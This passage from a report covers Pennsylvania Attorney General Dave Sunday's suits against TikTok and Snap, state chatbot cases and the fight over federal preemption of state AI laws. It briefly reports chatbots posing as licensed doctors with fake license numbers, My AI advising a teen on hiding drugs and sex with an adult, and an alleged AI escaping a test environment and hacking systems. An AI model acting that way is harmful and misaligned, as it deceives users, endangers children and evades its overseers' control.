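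Each complaint has three counts under the consumer protection statute, the first of which concerns age ratings. Apple asks every developer how much profanity, sexual content, drug use and mature material its app contains, and the answers determine the rating that parents see. Both companies answered "infrequent" or "infrequent/mild" and received ratings of 12+ and later 13+. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General argues in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. TikTok Inc* (2026) that honest answers would have produced a rating of at least 16+, and that parental controls on many children's phones would then have blocked the download.

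To test Snap's answers, an investigator used a new iPhone to set up an account with a 13-year-old's birthday. The account gave access to simulated sex, extreme profanity and videos of young men rolling cannabis. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Pennsylvania sues Snap over Snapchat's teen age rating* that the case "rests on" this account. The account supports the first count, but a list of examples shows only that a child can find such material. To prove that the material is frequent, the office will need figures on how much of it children see.

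The second and third counts depend more on design. The office alleges that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay video and late-night notifications are addictive. It argues that the companies deceived families by not warning them, and that the features are unfair in themselves.

#### The claim about Snapchat's chatbot

Snapchat users can message My AI, a chatbot that appears alongside their friends. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Snap, Inc* (2026), the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General alleges that Snap released the chatbot to young users "without adequate vetting or safety measures". The third count lists My AI, location sharing, and tools for adding friends as high-risk design features.

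The chatbot, My AI, appears in only six of the complaint's 168 numbered paragraphs. The main public evidence about it is a test by a Washington Post columnist, who used an account registered to a 13-year-old. My AI gave advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and on having sex for the first time with a 31-year-old partner. The column dates from March 2023, a month before Snap opened the chatbot to all users, so it is weak evidence about the current version. The office also cites internal Snap documents, but their contents are blacked out in the public copy of the complaint.

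Utah had made such a claim before Sunday did, in a suit that included My AI. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the suit in *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users*. Utah's attorney general later led the xAI letter with Sunday.

The third count could still matter a great deal for chatbots. The office cites three clauses of the statute for this count, and all three concern false claims or deceptive conduct, so Snap can argue that Pennsylvania law does not prohibit a design merely because it is unfair. If the court accepts the count anyway, Sunday could use the same theory against a companion chatbot that encourages children to depend on it, even if its developer never made a false claim.

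Snap denies the allegations. Its spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company was "disappointed they have chosen litigation rather than working with us". That criticism is awkward for Sunday, who says he prefers to work with companies. The public complaint mentions no earlier negotiations, although complaints seldom do. The outcome he wants does fit his stated aims. He is seeking penalties, but he described the end goal as "an overhaul of how Snapchat markets and advertises its app", according to WHYY's *Pa. attorney general sues Snapchat for addictiveness and disappearing messages* (2026).

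### The chatbot cases that others brought

Pennsylvania's main chatbot lawsuit came from Democratic Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, not from Sunday. In May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies over Character.AI chatbots that presented themselves as licensed doctors. The administration asked the Commonwealth Court to stop the chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery" and called the suit the first of its kind by a governor, according to 6abc's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026).

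The case grew out of a task force that the Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, set up in February. The legal theory is narrower than most of those in the attorneys general's letters and should be easier to prove, because the state does not have to show that a chatbot caused a death or made a child dependent. A key piece of the state's evidence is that a chatbot gave a user a false Pennsylvania medical license number.

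The company's bankruptcy in October complicates the case but does not necessarily end it. Federal bankruptcy law generally lets governments keep enforcing their regulations against a bankrupt company, though it limits their ability to collect money.

About a month after the suit, the news organization Spotlight PA could still get chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI to give false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* that, under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The Replika chatbot at first declined to give medical advice and gave a license number only after the reporter told the chatbot it was a doctor.

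Sunday's office said it would share information with the governor's office and other agencies and keep referral channels open. "We all have our lanes of duty, as specified by statute," he said. The Department of State handles licensing, which helps explain why it took the lead. But the consumer protection statute also covers false claims about a service, so Sunday could probably have brought a related case.

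#### The October suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Pennsylvania was not among them, although Sunday had led the December letter with West Virginia's attorney general.

The states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Some of their claims go beyond child safety. Zweifel-Keegan reported that Arizona also objects to unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice and accuses the company of hiding incidents in which its AI escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. Arkansas added claims of negligence and public nuisance. The states want penalties, data deletion and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts particular safeguards. They filed in their own courts so local juries would hear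 the cases.

OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). In August, OpenAI had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. Fortune noted that all of the states' allegations may predate that version, but the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

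Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans like Sunday, so party does not explain Pennsylvania's absence. The strength of the evidence may be part of the reason. Zweifel-Keegan described the shared evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts, as limited for now. The states had years of investigation and internal company documents to use against Meta.

By mid-October Sunday had not sued any company whose main business is AI. His office later joined the 40 attorneys general who raised child safety in Character Technologies' bankruptcy. If he sues a chatbot developer, he could adapt a claim he has already made against TikTok and Snap. Arizona makes a similar claim against OpenAI, which it accuses of misstating its App Store rating.

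### Are letters and talks too slow?

Sunday's record supports both sides of this argument. The states began investigating social media companies in 2021 and settled with Meta in 2026. A child who was 13 at the start was 18 by the end, too old to benefit from the new limits. If a company will fix its product after a meeting, children are protected years earlier and the state saves the cost of a trial. Lawsuits also strain an attorney general's resources. Sunday's office is working with the private firm Cooper & Kirk in the TikTok and Snap cases.

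But Meta accepted time limits and an outside auditor only after the trial had begun. The letters have produced no public commitment of that kind. Replika and Nomi AI received both the August and December 2025 letters, and the December letter warned about unlicensed mental health advice. Six months later, their chatbots would still pose as licensed doctors. Persuasion will probably work better on large companies with reputations to protect than on small ones whose customers come for role-play.

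The Express reported that observers think the issue is helping Sunday build a political brand, while he says it is personal for him as the father of an 11-year-old. Both can be true, and the cause can be good even if it helps him politically. Lawsuits also bring publicity, so political advantage does not explain why he would choose letters instead.

More seriously, outsiders cannot judge private talks. A complaint is at least partly public, and a judge will eventually rule on it. Sunday says that many companies want to correct their products, but parents cannot find out which companies he means or what they have changed.

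## Why does Sunday oppose federal preemption of state AI laws?

Sunday wants to keep the state laws that let him prosecute people and sue companies over AI harm. Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, could take some of them away. It could also weaken his preferred method, negotiation backed by the threat of a lawsuit. He has opposed preemption since 2025, although the president, a fellow Republican, wants it.

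### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can pass a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Even without such a ban, a court can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one or that enters a field Congress has taken over completely. Federal agencies can override state law through regulations only if Congress has given them that power, and a president cannot override it by executive order alone.

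How much authority a state would lose to federal preemption depends on the wording of the federal law. Some state laws apply only to AI, such as a rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is not human. Others, such as consumer protection and fraud laws, apply to every business, including AI companies. In 2026, attorneys general were mostly using these general laws against AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). A narrow federal ban on state AI laws would not affect those cases. Under a broader ban, a company could argue that a consumer protection suit over its chatbot amounted to AI regulation.

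### Two attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to its budget bill. Forty attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, wrote to Congress opposing it, and the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted that state lawmakers from both parties had also campaigned against the measure.

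The idea returned that November, when House leaders considered adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as CNHI's *Pa. laws regulating AI at risk of potential federal moratorium* reported. On November 25, Sunday and 35 other attorneys general sent congressional leaders a letter opposing the plan. New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire led the effort.

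The signers argued that a broad ban would keep states from responding quickly to new risks, especially to children and older people. According to NAAG, they pointed to existing state laws against explicit deepfakes, voter deception, spam calls and the use of algorithms to set rents. They also asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules. They warned of "disastrous consequences" if nobody regulated AI (Insurance Journal, 2025).

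Sunday's own argument was mostly about crime. The day before his office publicized the letter, it announced the arrest of two men over AI-generated CSAM. In *AG Sunday Joins Coalition Objecting to Federal Moratorium on State Regulation*, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General warned that Congress might strip states of the power to act against people who use AI "to cause harm". That was a worst-case reading, because a moratorium on rules for AI developers would not stop a state from prosecuting someone for making abuse images. A loosely written one, however, might give defense lawyers an argument against such charges.

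Congress did not pass the moratorium, and Trump turned to an executive order.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. The text, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not cancel any state law. Trump instead told federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The US attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.
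- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on it would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider giving certain grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce it.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission were to look at whether federal rules could override state ones.
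- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The grant conditions could affect even laws that would survive in court, because a state might stop enforcing a valid law to keep its funding.

Trump's order makes an exception for child safety only in its instructions for the draft law, which must not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state protections for children. The exception does not apply to the task force, and the memo that created the task force, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), contains no such exception either. However, Keystone Newsroom's *Pa.’s Sunday, lawmakers contend with Trump order blocking state AI regulations* reported that the task force could sue states "with exceptions for child safety protections".

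### Sunday's response

Four days after Trump signed the order, Sunday called it "kind of vague" and said Pennsylvania would have to wait and see what it turned into. He said he could "understand" the wish for one set of rules, but added, "obviously, we disagree with preempting state regulations." If anyone challenged a Pennsylvania law as unconstitutional, he said, "we will absolutely defend it." He said he would also tell prosecutors to keep bringing cases over AI-generated pornography. He told Keystone Newsroom that the attorneys general had not written their December letter to AI companies in reaction to the order.

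Sunday's promise to defend state laws adds little to his existing duties, because defending them is already part of his job. He did not promise to sue over the order itself. In his first budget hearings as attorney general, he had said he stayed out of other states' challenge to an earlier Trump order because the best long-term outcome was to negotiate, according to KYW Newsradio's *Pa. AG Dave Sunday discusses priorities and explains early decisions in budget*. He takes a similar approach to AI companies.

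### What the child-safety exception is worth

In February 2026, the White House told Utah lawmakers that it was "categorically opposed" to House Bill 286. The bill, from Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of the most advanced AI to publish plans for preventing catastrophic risks and risks to children, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

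The White House may have objected mainly to the section on catastrophic risks, and it might not fight a bill that dealt only with children. But it opposed the whole bill, so a state that puts child safety into a wider AI law cannot count on the exception. Not all supporters of the order want to go that far. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, recommended in *An America First Federal AI Framework* that a federal framework distinguish child-safety protections from what it called ideological mandates.

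Voter opinion also helps explain why a Republican attorney general can disagree with Trump on this. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* cited a poll in which 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the tech industry's growth. The Institute for Family Studies, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for child safety rules, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

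### The case for one national rule

Trump argues in his order that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This is a fair point, because much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed, so a company with ten employees may need nearly as much legal advice as one with ten thousand. Jonathan Greer, who heads the Insurance Federation of Pennsylvania, made a similar argument to a state House committee. He said that insurers had struggled with differing state requirements on electronic medical records until Congress passed a national law, and that AI was "made for a federal fix".

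Another objection to leaving AI regulation to the states is that it can be undemocratic. Developers tend to build one product for the whole country, so a strict California law can determine what people in Pennsylvania get, even though they had no say in it.

The order also describes a race with foreign adversaries that American companies cannot win under "cumbersome regulation". That could be true of laws that slow research on new models, but it is much less convincing for the measures Sunday has asked for, such as on-screen warnings or limits on what a chatbot says to children, which affect the finished product. A Chinese company that offered a chatbot in Pennsylvania would have to follow the same state laws. The start-up argument is also weaker when a law exempts small developers, as Utah's bill did.

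The attorneys general's best reply is that a moratorium without federal rules would leave people with less protection. Representative Arvind Venkat, who sponsored Pennsylvania's bill on AI in health care, told the same committee that "there are no real federal regulations". Attorneys general also have a personal stake, because preemption would reduce their power. That is a reason to check their claims about what a particular bill would do, but it does not refute their argument about the lack of federal rules.

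### Sunday's objection to bills that do contain rules

Sunday has also opposed preemption in bills that would create federal protections, so the argument about a gap cannot be his whole case. In February 2026, he and 39 other attorneys general objected to the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act because it limited what states could do. They preferred the Senate version, which would give platforms a duty of care toward children and let states go further, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

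In May he joined a coalition of 44 against another House bill, the KIDS Act. It would make platforms turn off addictive feeds for minors by default, check ages before showing mature content and give parents monitoring tools, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Bipartisan AG Group Opposes Federal KIDS Act for Curtailing Authority* (2026). The rules are substantial, and some resemble what Pennsylvania later won from Meta. But the coalition warned that the bill would override state laws on a range of online harms to children, including harms from AI chatbots. Sunday told WPXI (2026) that it "would weaken states' ability to protect children online".

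Sunday accepts federal rules as a minimum, but not as a limit on the states. A federal minimum protects children in states that do nothing and lets other states act when a new product causes a new kind of harm. But companies could still face 50 sets of rules, the problem that supporters of preemption want to solve.

### What the federal government did in 2026

The Justice Department's first major action was against Colorado, whose law on discrimination by AI systems was the only state law named in Trump's order. xAI sued over the law in April, and the department joined the case on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported the department's argument that the law would force developers to discriminate by race and sex, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI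 in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's press statement did not mention the task force.

Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to consumers, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Industry had opposed the original law for years, so the lawsuit was not the only pressure on the state. Still, Colorado shows that the federal government can get a state law weakened without winning in court.

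In August, the Justice Department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on fake nude images, but it filed only a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to suspend the law mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and that he did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for the states than it may look. xAI appealed the same day.

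On July 1, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed its law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, courts will not have to follow it, because a policy statement is not a regulation.

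Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, found in June that states were nonetheless passing more AI laws than before, though narrower ones, including laws on how chatbots interact with children.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Their FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar new state requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for people and businesses that use AI.

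On November 19 Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the bill would go before a Democratic House in January 2027. Congress had passed no preemption law by the end of November 2026.

Sunday has taken no known position on Trahan's version, though it is close to what he wanted for children's online safety. He also did not sign a September letter in which 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI without preempting the states. That coalition also called for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace AI development (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). Sunday may have objected to those demands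 rather than changed his mind about preemption.

### Which Pennsylvania laws are at risk

The consumer protection statute, Sunday's main tool against companies, is fairly safe from preemption. It does not mention AI, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve general laws of this kind. The FTC's theory also poses little threat, because it concerns state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers, while a deception case concerns false ones. The KIDS Act is a bigger threat because, depending on how courts read it, a company might argue that it also blocks consumer protection suits over chatbots' harm to children.

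Act 125, the state's law on AI-generated CSAM, is also at little risk, though Sunday featured it prominently when he argued against the moratorium. Unlike Minnesota's ban, it places no duties on developers, and the FRONTIER Act would leave it in place. The task force could challenge it in theory, but would struggle to find legal grounds, since states and the federal government have long prosecuted the same crimes. A more realistic danger is that a defendant charged over wholly computer-generated images could raise a free-speech challenge, with or without preemption.

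Laws that Pennsylvania has considered but not passed are more vulnerable to federal preemption. The KIDS Act could block a state law on children's chatbots. Venkat's health care bill would require insurers and providers to tell patients when they use AI, and Trump ordered the Commerce Department to look for disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment. Without Trahan's change, the FRONTIER Act would prevent Pennsylvania from requiring outside audits of AI developers, a safeguard Sunday asked companies to accept voluntarily in December 2025.

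For now, Sunday is mostly defending Pennsylvania's freedom to pass AI laws later. That fits his view that legislators should study AI before they regulate it, since a state that waits would lose the most if Congress barred state laws first.
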